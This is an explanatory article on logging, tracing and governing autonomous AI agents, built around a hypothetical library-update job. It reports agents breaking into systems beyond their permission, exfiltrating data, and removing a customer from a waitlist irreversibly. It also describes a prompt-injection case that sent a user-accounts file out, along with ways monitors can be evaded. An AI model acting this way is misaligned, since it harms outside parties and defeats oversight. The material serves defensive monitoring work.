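# Monitoring what autonomous AI agents say to each other and do in the world

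## What agents do and what can be recorded

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that the model's output can trigger actions such as editing a file, running a command, sending a request to a website, or handing part of a job to another agent. Monitoring agents means recording these actions and the agents' messages, and checking the records for trouble. Engineers have long monitored web services and computer networks this way, and much of their vocabulary and tooling has carried over. These terms and tools fit agents imperfectly because the model generates each step during the job, so engineers can't inspect the steps beforehand as they can a conventional program's source code.

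In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI software, and by October OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organisations to possible unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company had admitted losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing. It also reports that Anthropic and Meta have both said their own systems broke into places they should not have.

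### The agent loop

The software around the model is called the harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how it works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working directory and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request that the harness run something, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness executes each tool call, appends the call and its result to the prompt, and queries the model again, until the model returns a final message. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

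The model produces only text, and the harness carries out the actions. A record of the text is evidence that the model requested an action, but showing whether the action took place and what it changed requires other evidence.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives the example of an agent asked to fix the failing tests for one file. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads the file and its tests, edits the file, and runs the tests again. It then reports in one sentence that the bug is fixed and all three tests pass. Someone who read only that sentence would know nothing about the edit. Anthropic counts this run as four turns because it calls each pass through the loop a "turn", while Bolin uses the word for the whole process from request to final message. Turn counts from two harnesses are therefore comparable only if both define the term the same way.

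A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a Codex conversation passes a certain length, the harness replaces the accumulated prompt with a shorter, partly encrypted version. The prompt at the end of a long run is therefore not a full record of the run. A full record exists only if the harness saves a transcript of the inputs, model output, tool calls and results during the run.

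### A routine job

Suppose a company's web service depends on a software library (a package of code that other people wrote), and the library needs an update. A coordinator agent gets the task. It changes the version number with shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and delegates the testing to a second agent, the tester. When the tests pass, the coordinator opens a change request through the API of the code host, the website where the company keeps its code. An API is the interface through which programs use such a site. A person must then approve the deployment before the new version goes live.

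The company has listed the network addresses that the job may contact. The tester's test command starts other programs, and one of them will connect to an address that is not on the list. That program might download test data or send the company's passwords to a stranger. In either case, the tester would report at the end that all tests pass.

The tester is a sub-agent, which is an agent that another agent starts for part of a job. It has its own loop and prompt. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) notes that some recent frameworks build sub-agents during the job from whatever skills and tools are available. A list of agents drawn up beforehand may therefore be incomplete. The code host is an outside service, which is software that somebody else runs and that the agent reaches over the network.

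Both agents may work inside a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits which files and addresses a command can reach. An agent said to "run in a sandbox" may still have tools that run outside it. According to Bolin, Codex's sandbox covers only the shell tool that comes with Codex, and tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

Two open standards matter for jobs of this kind. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives agents a uniform way to connect to tools and data sources. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents from different makers find one another, hand over tasks and return results (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack*, 2026).

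### Where activity is visible

There are five places from which somebody could watch this job, and the connection to the unlisted address looks different from each.

The operator of the model's servers handles every prompt and output, including the tester's request to run the test command. The operator can see an action's effects only if the harness includes them in the next prompt. The operator also may not keep the records. Bolin explains that for some customers, under an arrangement called Zero Data Retention, OpenAI keeps a decryption key but not the customer's data.

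The harness usually keeps the fullest record of the run. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) says this record typically includes every model call, tool call, read or write of the agent's stored memory, and branch in its decisions. Whoever runs the harness holds the record, and Anthropic, for example, offers to host the harness for customers. The record shows the test command as one tool call with one result, but it omits the programs that the command starts, which is a serious gap. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) says that a single shell command is enough to escape this kind of instrumentation.

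An operator can place a gateway, a program that relays the agents' requests to tools and to each other, at the tool or message boundary. Its log would contain the coordinator's handover to the tester and the call that opens the change request, even if a harness failed to record them. It would not contain the reasons for either, or traffic that takes another route, such as the test program's connection.

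The unlisted address does appear in the records of the operating system and the network. These can cover every program that starts, every file it opens and every connection it makes, whether or not the agent's developers foresaw it. However, they don't show the purpose of these actions. A monitor at this level records that the agent wrote a script, but Zheng and colleagues point out that it cannot distinguish a script for analysing data from one for an attack.

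The service that receives the action also keeps a record. The code host logs which account opened a change request and when, and the agent can't easily alter that log because someone else runs the code host. But the log may not identify which agent used the account or on whose instructions, and it doesn't show whether the change was good. A web service returns the code 200 when it has handled a request successfully, but *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) cautions that this code is not evidence of correctness.

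Combining records from two of these places can show what neither shows alone. Zheng and colleagues built AgentSight to match the text going to and from the model with events in the operating system. They tested it on an agent asked to build a piece of software whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt, an attack called indirect prompt injection. The agent read a system file of user accounts and sent it to an outside server. AgentSight merged 521 events into 37, and a second language model reviewed those 37 and rated the run a likely attack because the actions did not fit the stated goal. This was one staged case, and the paper gives no false alarm rate, so it is still unclear how often such a monitor would be right in ordinary use.

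Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* and found that most logging schemes sit inside the agent's own software and only a few also observe it from outside. They also found that developers record the links between agents less consistently than the activity within each one. In the library job, that would mean good records of the coordinator and the tester but no reliable way to show that the coordinator set the tester to work.

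### Logs, metrics, spans and traces

Telemetry is the data that a running system sends out about its own activity. The usual terms for its forms come from conventional software. OpenTelemetry, an open-source toolkit for producing telemetry, defines them in its *Observability primer*. A log is a timestamped message, such as one recording that the coordinator opened a change request at 14:02, though people also use the word for a whole file of such messages. A metric is a number that sums up activity over a period, such as the share of tool calls that failed in the past hour. A span records one operation, with its start, its end, descriptive attributes and a link to the operation that caused it. A trace consists of all the spans of one job, under a shared identifier.

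Cut down to its main spans, a trace of the library job might look like this, with each operation indented under the one that caused it:

```
Update the library (coordinator)
  Model call
  Shell command: change the version number
  Task for the tester
    Model call
    Shell command: run the tests
  API call to the code host: open a change request
  Deployment, after a person's approval
```

No span records the connection to the unlisted address, because spans come only from code instrumented to emit them, and nobody has instrumented the program that opens the connection.

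The tester's spans appear under the coordinator's only if the coordinator passes the trace's identifier along with the task. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system without that link, in which five agents each write their own log. An engineer who wants to follow one request has to join the logs of all the agents it reached.

### Logging, monitoring, gating and evaluation

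Logging, monitoring, gating and evaluation are often used interchangeably, but a product that offers one may not offer the others. Logging means keeping a record, as when the harness writes the test command and its output to a file. Monitoring means checking that record for signs of trouble, which a program, another model or a person can do. Gating means holding back an action, such as deploying the new library, until a rule or a person allows it. Evaluation means testing an agent before anyone relies on it, for instance by giving the tester practice projects with known bugs.

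Current observability tools collect data for later inspection but do not change what the agent does during the run, a limitation that *AI Runtime Infrastructure* (2026) criticizes. Gates do change what the agent does, but each gate checks only the request it receives. Anthropic's harness lets a developer approve commands in advance by pattern, such as every command that begins with "npm", a common tool for managing JavaScript libraries. Under such a rule, the tester could run its tests without asking anyone, and the tests could start any program. The connection to the unlisted address would then get through even though the gate was working as designed.

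When Anthropic's harness denies a call, the model receives the rejection as its tool result and typically tries a different approach or reports that it cannot proceed. Chetan Arora, who teaches software systems and cybersecurity at Monash University, told The Indian Express in October 2026 that a monitoring system should treat a denied attempt followed by another route as a red flag. That seems right for the case he was discussing, in which an agent reached a government website after a refusal. But if retrying is ordinary behaviour, an alert on every retry will mostly waste people's time. The alert must depend on whether the agent is allowed to take the second route, which requires someone to have written down what the agent may do.

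Monitoring can also stop actions before they run. METR, a research organisation that studies AI safety, has described a set-up in which one AI system reviews each action that another proposes and pauses for a human reviewer if the action looks harmful. The Indian Express reports that METR named several ways for this to fail: the action may fall outside the monitor's criteria, never reach the monitor, or evade detection, or the human reviewer may approve it by mistake.

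As for evaluation, it is no substitute for watching. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were under evaluation at the time.

### Who reads the records

The operator, who runs the agents, wants to know whether the job worked and, if not, which step went wrong. That step may come long before the failure. *Towards an Agent Operating System* gives the example of an out-of-date memory entry at step 3 that causes a failure at step 18, so a record of only the last few steps would leave out the cause.

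A security responder steps in after an alert and needs to know what the agent has reached and whether it is still active. For the library job, the responder wants the unlisted address, the program that contacted it and the data that left, within minutes if possible. The auditor comes later and asks whether the agent had permission for its actions and who gave that permission. Older monitoring relied mainly on records of processor load and memory use, which cannot show either. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) calls for a record of what the agent observed, what it proposed, what the policy decided, which tool ran and what the result was.

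The affected third party wants to know what somebody else's agent did to its systems. Here, that could be the owner of the unlisted address, who may have a log of an incoming connection but probably can't tell that an agent made it, or why. The company that runs the tester has the rest of the information. Arora thinks good tools do not yet exist for monitoring an exchange that spans two organisations, since neither can see all of it. Until they do, the third party depends on the operator's records and its willingness to share them.

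## Deciding what to record: identity, authority and risk

A company could turn on every log its tools offer and still not know whether the tester had permission to contact the unlisted address. Wang and colleagues explain that a logging program can copy prompts, results and timings as each call happens, but it records the permission behind a call only if somebody attaches it. Otherwise, analysts can only infer the permission afterwards. Before installing any instrumentation, a team therefore needs to list the agents, write down what each may do in a given task, rank their actions by potential harm, and choose which fields to record based on the questions people will ask later.

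### Listing the agents

The inventory has one entry for each agent, with its owner, its purpose, its credentials and the systems it can reach. A credential is what a program presents to prove its identity, such as a key or a signed token. In the library job, the coordinator's entry would list the engineer responsible for it, its purpose of updating libraries, the account it uses to open change requests, and its access to the repository, the code host and the tester. The tester needs a copy of the code and a place to run it, but no account on the code host.

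An agent's owner is often the hardest detail to record. Ben Beath, chief AI officer at the technology consultancy Avanade, has a rule that no agent goes live without a clearly identified person to contact if it breaks. He says in IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI* that people in his position often find nobody can name that person.

The list of systems an agent can reach should include any systems it can reach through them. Infosecurity Magazine reported that during the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents gained unauthorized internet access by exploiting vulnerabilities in Artifactory, an internal service that supplies software packages. An inventory that described such a service only as a source of packages would miss that route to the internet.

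When a framework creates sub-agents during a job, the harness can add each one to the inventory as it starts. The inventory can also list which agents may start others and within what limits.

### An identity for each agent and each run

If five of the company's agents share one account on the code host, the host's log might show that the account opened a change request at 14:02, but not which agent opened it. If the coordinator instead borrows an engineer's token, the log shows the engineer's name, and nobody can tell from it whether she opened the request herself. An investigator can sometimes find out who acted by comparing the log's times with the harness's transcripts, but only if the transcripts are complete and no two agents did similar things at about the same moment. With a shared account, a responder also can't cut off one agent without cutting off all five.

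*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every agent have exactly one unique identifier and short-lived credentials that prove the agent controls it. The paper's six authors work at companies that include AWS, OpenAI and Okta. It calls fixed API keys, long-lived strings that work like passwords, an "antipattern" because anyone who obtains a key can use it and the key does not show who is using it.

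They also want to keep credentials away from the language model, because a hidden prompt could make it disclose them. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes designs in which a separate program, the custodian, holds the credentials, checks that the agent has permission, and carries out the operation itself. The custodian is a good place to keep a log because every use of the credentials passes through it. But the log would not include the test program's connection to the unlisted address, because that connection needs no credential.

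If the coordinator runs forty times a day, the record needs an identifier for each run as well as one for the agent. In the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only as long as the task. For monitoring, it makes sense to have both, because a stable identifier shows how one agent behaves over months and a new one for each run shows which job an action belonged to. Logs should contain a token's identifier or a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the token) rather than the whole token, as Kasselman and colleagues recommend, because a thief who finds the whole token in a log may be able to use it.

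### From the person to the sub-agent

The coordinator acts for an engineer, and the tester acts for the coordinator. An auditor should be able to follow these links from any action back to the engineer.

Workable methods exist for the link between the engineer and the coordinator. Many use OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing a password. *AI Identity* (2026) describes how this works for agents. The coordinator sends its own credential and the engineer's token to an authorisation server, which issues a new token that names the engineer in one field and the coordinator in another. When the coordinator opens the change request with this token, the code host can log both names.

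The link between the coordinator and the tester is harder to verify. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls it recursive delegation when an agent passes on a sub-task along with part of its own authority. According to *AI Identity*, no production-ready standard lets every service along a chain of these delegations trace the authority back to the person who started it. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a formal proof that one unverifiable agent undermines verification for every agent after it in the chain.

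A workaround is possible within one company because the company issues all the identifiers. Whenever one agent starts another, the harness can record both identifiers, the task and the permissions that the first agent passed on. If several coordinators share a tester, the record of each of the tester's actions also needs the identifier of the coordinator that requested it. This matters when somebody withdraws a permission. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a research system, VERA, in which a shared agent keeps its access as long as one independent path of authorisation remains valid. An outside service can't check any of these records, so it has to trust the company.

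### Standards in progress

Official bodies have so far published more questions than answers about agent identity. Booth and colleagues ask what information an agent's identity must contain, how to tie an agent's actions to a person's authorisation, and how to make agents' logs tamper-proof. They list software development and deployment as a possible use case. Their initial project leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, so it won't help the owner of the unlisted address find out whose agent made the connection. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which announces a talk on 10 November 2026 about NIST's next steps.

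In May 2026, six security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States issued joint guidance on adopting agents (CISA, 2026). The guidance recommends introducing agents gradually, limiting them to low-risk tasks, strictly controlling their privileges, managing their identities well and monitoring them continuously (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026).

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, has gone further towards a specification. One of its working groups adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, and by September 2026 had replaced it with its own version. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, so its requirements are still proposals. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) extends the draft to platforms that host many agents for each customer. Carleton, who works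 at Anthropic, proposes identifiers that a platform can never reassign. If a platform reused an identifier, an investigator could trace an old log entry to the wrong agent.

### Writing the authority boundary

An authority boundary is a written statement of what an agent may do, to what and for whom, in a given task. For the library job it might look like this:

```
Task:         update one library in the web service
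For:          the engineer who owns the service
Valid:        four hours from the start of the run
Coordinator:  may edit the file that lists library versions,
              start one tester, open one change request
Tester:       may read a copy of the code and run its tests
Network:      the code host and the package registry
Ask first:    deployment; any other network address
Never:        read production passwords; edit logs
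```

A program can check each of these lines against a record, which it could not do with an instruction such as "test the update carefully". Enforcing them is harder. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out that the A2A protocol standardises only broad permissions. That covers permission to use the code host, but permission to open a single change request needs an additional mechanism.

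Two research proposals would let services verify a boundary of this kind. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) gives each task a credential containing the identifiers of the agent and its user, the task definition, the permissions and a period of validity. The owner passes a biometric check, and the software then signs the credential with the owner's private key. The signature shows that the owner approved the permissions, but they may still be too broad for the task. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes looking up an agent's authority each time somebody relies on it, in the same versioned record that governs the organisation's human delegates. Keeping the versions is useful even without the rest of the scheme, because an auditor needs the boundary that was in force when the agent acted, which may differ from the current one.

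### How complete a boundary can be

Chetan Arora of Monash University told The Indian Express that a monitoring system "can only be as good as the boundary it checks against". He expects organisations that never specify what their agents may do to accumulate dashboards that compare activity with a vague idea of good behaviour. He also warns that an agent's powers can grow gradually as it gains access to more tools, without any one change looking like an incident. A written boundary lets people check the agent's combined powers against what it is allowed to do.

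His argument fits the case of the OpenAI agent that got into an Australian government website. The agent's task was to synthesise publicly available data on medical spending, but it ended up with files that were not public. A person would understand "publicly available" as a limit, but a program could check that limit only with a list of permitted sites or some test of whether a file is public.

Still, Arora's claim is a little too strong, because a monitor can flag unusual traffic without knowing the boundary of the task. Infosecurity Magazine reports that monitoring at the UK AI Security Institute detected unusual data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and that staff contained the incident within an hour. But a responder does need to know the boundary to decide whether the unusual activity was also forbidden.

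The main difficulty with Arora's advice is that nobody can write a complete boundary for an open-ended task. Booth and colleagues ask how to establish "least privilege", only the permissions a job needs, when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions. Kasselman and colleagues expect somebody to translate the task into permissions before the agent requests access, but they leave the method out of their draft's scope. In the library job, the new version's tests might have a good reason to download data from an address that the list's author didn't know about. The monitor would then be wrong to treat every unlisted address as an attack, but it can't ignore them all either, because it would miss a theft that used one.

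A reasonable course between these positions is to list the prohibitions and the permissions the team foresees, and to send everything else to a person. The prohibitions can often be complete even when the permissions are not, since a ban on reading production passwords holds whatever route the agent takes. Kasselman and colleagues describe one way to refer these requests, in which the user gets a phone notification and approves or denies the extra access. They insist that the authorisation server must issue a grant and that a click in the agent's own interface is not enough. They acknowledge that the existing protocol fits poorly with requests made in the middle of a run.

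People who receive dozens of requests a day under this approach will probably stop reading them, so a boundary that produces that many needs redrawing. Each approved exception should go into a new version of the boundary with an expiry date, or the exceptions will add up to the gradual expansion that Arora warns about.

### Ranking the actions

How closely to watch an action depends on whether anyone can undo it, how many systems or people it reaches, and whether it affects outsiders. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user. Without the user's explicit approval, the assistant removed another customer from a waiting list, and it could not reverse the change. The action affected few people, and a ranking based only on money or the number of records would have put it near the bottom, even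 though it harmed somebody who had no part in the task.

Singapore's governance framework for agents uses an overlapping set of factors, which Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* lists as the field's tolerance for error, access to sensitive data, the reversibility of actions and the complexity of the task. Access to sensitive data is partly a question of reversibility, because nobody can reliably recall data once it has left the system.

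In the library job, changing the version number ranks low because it affects only one copy of the code and anyone can change it back. Opening a change request ranks slightly higher because colleagues see it and may act on it. Deployment ranks high because, although the company can restore the old version, customers may already have run into the new one's faults.

A team is likely to underrate the test command, which sounds harmless but can start any program that the tests call for. The team should therefore rank it by what the sandbox permits. The command belongs at the top with deployment if the sandbox has open network access and contains passwords, but it can rank lower if the sandbox blocks unlisted addresses and contains no passwords.

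Sources differ on how far the ranking should determine what to record. According to TechInformed, the joint guidance tells operators to monitor all agent operations, including prompts, tool calls, memory, internal reasoning, decisions and actions. Infosecurity Magazine argues that an agent that summarises public documents needs less telemetry than one that can move money or reach production systems. A team can reconcile the two by keeping a short entry for every action and adding the full content and the operating system's records for high-ranked ones. Even trivial actions should have an entry because some will turn out to have started something serious.

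### From questions to fields

Kasselman and colleagues give a minimum list for records of authorisation. Each deployment must record:

- the agent's identifier
- the user or system for whom it acts, if any
- the tool or resource
- the action requested and the decision on it
- the time and an identifier that links related entries
- any assessment of the agent's software, environment or risk that influenced the decision
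- any later withdrawal of access, with its cause

This list is a good start, but it omits the result of the action and the agent that delegated the task. An auditor with only these fields could learn that the tester had permission to run a command, but not what the command did or that the coordinator had asked for it.

Wang and colleagues use a broader checklist, comparing approaches to agent logging by ten criteria that cover where, what and how each approach logs.

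| Dimension | Criterion | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Where | Execution | Links the events of a whole run |
| Where | Invocation | Captures individual calls to models or tools |
| Where | Communication | Captures messages, handovers or protocol exchanges between agents or components |
| What | Execution context | Records the changing state of agents, with their identities or relations |
| What | Input and result | Records prompts and responses, or arguments and returned results |
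| What | Runtime metadata | Records times, delays, token use or cost |
| What | Reasoning | Records plans or rationales that the agent states explicitly |
| What | Permission information | Records the permissions, scopes or constraints that apply to an action |
| How | Integrated instrumentation | Collects data from inside the agent's software |
| How | Boundary interception | Collects data at a tool, gateway, protocol or system boundary |

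The survey applies these ten criteria to 16 of its 90 studies, the ones mainly about logging. Its discussion names five approaches that capture communication between agents or components, and three that record permissions. Only two, by Mishra and colleagues and by Pathak and colleagues, are in both groups. The count of three for permissions may be too high, because the survey's definition excludes approaches that record only identities and relations. Yet the survey describes the third approach, by Kaptein and colleagues, as preserving agents' identities and execution paths so that a policy can judge their actions. The survey also leaves out industrial documentation, so commercial products may do better or worse. A buyer can ask a supplier about the same criteria.

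A checklist shows which kinds of information exist, but the team still has to choose which fields to record for its own job. It can list the questions that the operator, the responder, the auditor and the affected third party would ask, then find where each answer is available. The table does this for the library job. Legal duties to log may add more fields.

| Question | Field that answers it | Where to capture it |
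|---|---|---|
| Which agent opened the change request, and for whom? | Identifiers of the agent, the run and the engineer | Token presented to the code host; the code host's log |
| What had the coordinator read before it chose the version? | Source and retrieval time of each input | Coordinator's harness |
| Who set the tester to work? | Identifiers of both agents, the task, the permissions passed on | Gateway or harness, at the handover |
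| What was the tester allowed to do at that time? | Version and expiry of the authority boundary | Store that holds the boundaries |
| Why did the test command run without approval? | The rule that matched and the decision | The harness's permission check |
| Which program contacted the unlisted address? | Program, the program that started it, address, time | Operating system |
| What could have left the company? | Files opened, amount of data sent | Operating system and network |
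| Who approved the deployment, and of what? | Approver, time, hash of the approved version | Deployment system |

These records come from at least five systems, and an investigator can combine them only if they share an identifier. The operating system's records are the most likely to lack one, because the operating system has no information about agents or runs unless somebody supplies it. One solution is to give each run its own sandbox and record which run used it. An investigator can then trace any connection from that sandbox to its run, even if the program that opened the connection has no instrumentation.

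Infosecurity Magazine suggests a way to test how well an existing system's records explain what an agent did. A team picks an agent in production and an important action it took the previous week. Using only existing records, the team then tries to identify the agent and its permissions, find the rule that allowed the action and what the agent had read beforehand, and put the events in order.

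## Tracing model calls and tool calls

A trace's shared identifier lets an investigator combine records from several systems, at least for operations whose code emits spans. OpenTelemetry also publishes naming conventions for these spans, so that one tool can read traces from agents built by different makers. Its older conventions had fields suited to web services, such as a request's HTTP method, but none for tokens, the small pieces of text that suppliers count to measure and charge for a model's work. OpenTelemetry set up a working group in April 2024 to fill such gaps (Greptime, 2026), and the group has since extended its work from model calls to agents, MCP tools and the capture of prompts.

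### How a run becomes a trace

When the coordinator's run starts, the harness creates a trace identifier and opens a span for the whole run. Before each model call, the harness opens another span with the same trace identifier and stores the identifier of the run's span as its parent. When the response arrives, the harness adds details such as the token counts and closes the span. It does the same for each tool call. The harness sends the spans to a collector, a program that receives telemetry and forwards it to a database. A viewer can fetch every span with the same trace identifier and use the parent identifiers to arrange them as a tree.

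Harnesses normally send a span only after it has ended, so a monitor that reads spans can't detect a long test run until the tests finish, when it is too late to stop them. The span for the agent's whole run arrives last. If the harness crashes before then, that span never arrives, and its child spans point to a parent that isn't in the database.

### Span types and their fields

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines the spans for model calls and tool executions, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines those for agents and workflows. The table's last column lists content that instrumentation should leave out by default.

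| Span type | Span name | Main fields | Optional content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model call | `chat` and the model's name | Provider, model requested, model that answered, reason for stopping, token counts | Instructions, messages in and out, tool definitions |
| Agent invocation | `invoke_agent` and the agent's name | Agent's identifier, name and version; conversation identifier; token counts | Instructions, messages in and out, tool definitions |
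| Workflow | `invoke_workflow` and the workflow's name | Workflow's name | Messages in and out |
| Tool execution | `execute_tool` and the tool's name | Tool's name and type, identifier of the call | Arguments, result |

Many services accept requests in OpenAI's format and pass them to other companies' models, so OpenTelemetry warns that the provider field may not name the actual provider. The name of the model that answered and the server's address are better evidence of the provider.

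A workflow span groups the work of several agents, and OpenTelemetry recommends it only for frameworks that distinguish workflows from agents. CrewAI, which has a separate concept of a "crew", should report workflow spans, but Google's ADK should not, because its workflows are agents. The same job can therefore appear to involve one more agent in ADK than in CrewAI. The library job needs no workflow span because its coordinator is an agent.

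None of these span types has a field for the authority boundary, the rule that allowed a call, or the person who approved it. Teams can add their own fields, and the version of the authority boundary is a good one to start with.

When an operation fails, its span gets the status "error" and an `error.type` field with a short label such as `timeout` or `500`. A successful operation normally leaves the status unset. But if two of the library's tests fail, the shell tool has still succeeded in returning the output, so the harness may record no error. A parent span also doesn't automatically inherit an error from its children. The coordinator could recover from a failed tool call and finish with its own status unset, so an alert that checks only the top span would miss the failure. Even when the status is accurate, confirming that a command did what its span describes requires records from the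 operating system.

### The library job in nine spans

The trace below covers the job up to the change request. Two simplifications keep it short. The coordinator's first model call requests both the version change and the handover to the tester, and the tester's harness returns the test output directly, without asking the model to write a report. All nine spans share the trace identifier `7c1f0e9a4b6d4a2f8e3b5d7092c6a814`. The table gives only the last two digits of each span's own identifier, so the first span, `5b8aa5a2d2c872e1`, appears as `e1`.

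| Span | Parent | Name | Start (s) | Duration (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | none | `invoke_agent coordinator` | 0.0 | 72.0 |
| e2 | e1 | `chat example-model` | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| e3 | e1 | `execute_tool shell` (change the version) | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| e4 | e1 | `invoke_agent tester` | 4.5 | 58.0 |
| e5 | e4 | `chat example-model` | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| e6 | e4 | `execute_tool shell` (run the tests) | 8.0 | 54.0 |
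| e7 | e1 | `chat example-model` | 62.5 | 5.0 |
| e8 | e1 | `execute_tool open_change_request` | 67.5 | 1.5 |
| e9 | e1 | `chat example-model` (final message) | 69.0 | 3.0 |

The tests took 54 of the 72 seconds. The nine durations add up to 201 seconds because each parent span's duration includes its children's. Adding up token counts can also count the same tokens twice, since an agent's span can include tokens that are also recorded for its model calls.

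A tool execution's parent is the agent that ran it, so the tree doesn't show which model call requested the tool. The tool call's identifier would show this, because it appears in both the tool span and the model's output, but instrumentation leaves out the output by default. In this trace the times are enough to match each tool to its model call, but they would not be if an agent had several model calls and tools running at once.

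The connection to the unlisted address happened during the 54 seconds of e6 but has no span of its own. An investigator can still compare the time window and agent from e6 with the operating system's records.

### Carrying the identifiers to the tester

The tester runs in its own process, perhaps on another machine, so the coordinator has to send it the trace identifier along with the task. For web requests, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) has standardised a header for this, called `traceparent`. The coordinator's request to the tester would carry this one:

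```
traceparent: 00-7c1f0e9a4b6d4a2f8e3b5d7092c6a814-5b8aa5a2d2c872e1-01
```

The header has four parts:

- `00` is the version of the format.
- The next 32 digits are the trace identifier, which the tester copies into its own spans.
- The next 16 digits identify the sender's current span, which becomes the parent of the tester's first span.
- `01` means that the sender is recording this trace.

The last part matters when a team records only some of its traces to save money, which is called sampling. If the coordinator's harness doesn't record a run, it sends `00` as the last part, and the tester's harness usually doesn't record the run either. One decision at the start can therefore leave both agents unrecorded, before anyone knows whether the run will go wrong.

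A `traceparent` header can be accompanied by `tracestate`, which holds data specific to a tracing product, and `baggage`, which holds named values that the sender chooses, such as a run identifier. Baggage can reach every service further down the chain, including other companies' services, so it is unsuitable for confidential data.

A `traceparent` header must match the W3C format exactly, because a receiver that follows the standard ignores a malformed header and starts a new trace. A design proposal from Kube Agentic Networking, a project for running agents on the Kubernetes platform, includes a sample trace in which an agent calls a tool named `delete_customer_data` and passes a `traceparent` header to the tool's server. The sample shortens the span identifier to eight digits, presumably for legibility, so a developer who copied that format into real code would break the trace.

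The header also doesn't verify who sent it. Any program that knows a trace identifier can put it in a request, and the resulting spans will appear in that trace. A parent link is therefore useful for finding a fault, but it is weaker evidence for an auditor who needs to know who authorized the tester.

### When a header goes missing

Suppose a proxy between the two agents removes the `traceparent` header and nothing else changes. The tester's harness finds no trace to join, so it creates a new trace identifier, and the job becomes two traces:

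```
Trace 7c1f0e9a4b6d4a2f8e3b5d7092c6a814   six spans, 72.0 s
e1 invoke_agent coordinator
   e2 chat example-model
   e3 execute_tool shell
      (58.0 s without a span)
   e7 chat example-model
   e8 execute_tool open_change_request
   e9 chat example-model

Trace d20b9f4c61e84375a8c7f1360e5b9d42   three spans, 58.0 s
e4 invoke_agent tester
   e5 chat example-model
   e6 execute_tool shell
```

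All nine spans still arrive and none has an error, so nothing draws attention to the fault. An engineer who opens the coordinator's trace sees a 58-second gap and no sign that a second agent existed. A responder who starts from the unlisted address can follow the trace back to e6 and e4, but not to the coordinator or the engineer it was working for. If several coordinators shared a tester, matching the two traces by time would be guesswork.

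A team can easily detect this fault if it knows which agents never start by themselves. The tester always works for a coordinator, so any trace with the tester at the top has lost its link to the coordinator. After a crash, by contrast, the tester's span has a parent listed, but that parent is missing from the database.

A second identifier can help rejoin the halves. Honeycomb, whose product displays traces, requires a conversation identifier on every agent span and uses it to group traces that belong together. The coordinator has to send this identifier to the tester too, and a proxy that removes one unfamiliar header may remove others, so it is safer to put the run's identifier in the task itself. The coordinator's harness can also record a span for the handover, which would stay in the coordinator's trace and fill the gap. Agents that exchange tasks over A2A need the same link.

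### Following a call into an MCP server

The coordinator might open the change request through an MCP server, a program that offers the code host's functions as tools. Span e8 shows the call from the coordinator's side. If the server also emits spans, its span can join the trace as a child of e8 and show how long the server took and whether it reported an error.

Many Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers run on the same machine as the agent and exchange messages with it through standard input and output, which have no HTTP headers to carry the trace identifiers. The conventions therefore put the identifiers in the message itself, in a field called `_meta`, which OpenObserve points out works for both local and remote servers. MCP has adopted this practice in a document with final status, which specifies the keys `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage` and the W3C formats for their values.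 Unlike other keys in `_meta`, these three have no prefix based on a domain name, because traces would break between products if each developer chose a different prefix.

For the change request, the message would look like this:

```
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "open_change_request",
    "_meta": {
      "traceparent":
        "00-7c1f0e9a4b6d4a2f8e3b5d7092c6a814-5b8aa5a2d2c872e8-01"
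    }
  }
}
```

The parent identifier now ends in e8 because the call comes from that span. The server reads the field and opens a span named after the method and the tool, here `tools/call open_change_request`. The official C# toolkit for MCP adopted this span naming in January 2026, according to GitHub's *Align telemetry with OpenTelemetry MCP semantic conventions* (2026). The toolkit also checks on the client's side for a surrounding agent span, which should keep one call from appearing twice.

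The link can depend on the version of a single package. Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, adds the identifiers to outgoing calls. To read them on the server's side, it has to modify private parts of the `mcp` package, which it does only for version 1 and only for servers in the same process. Version 2 passes the identifiers on by itself. A remote server on version 1 may therefore leave the trace broken even though both sides advertise support for OpenTelemetry.

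### Prompts, arguments and results

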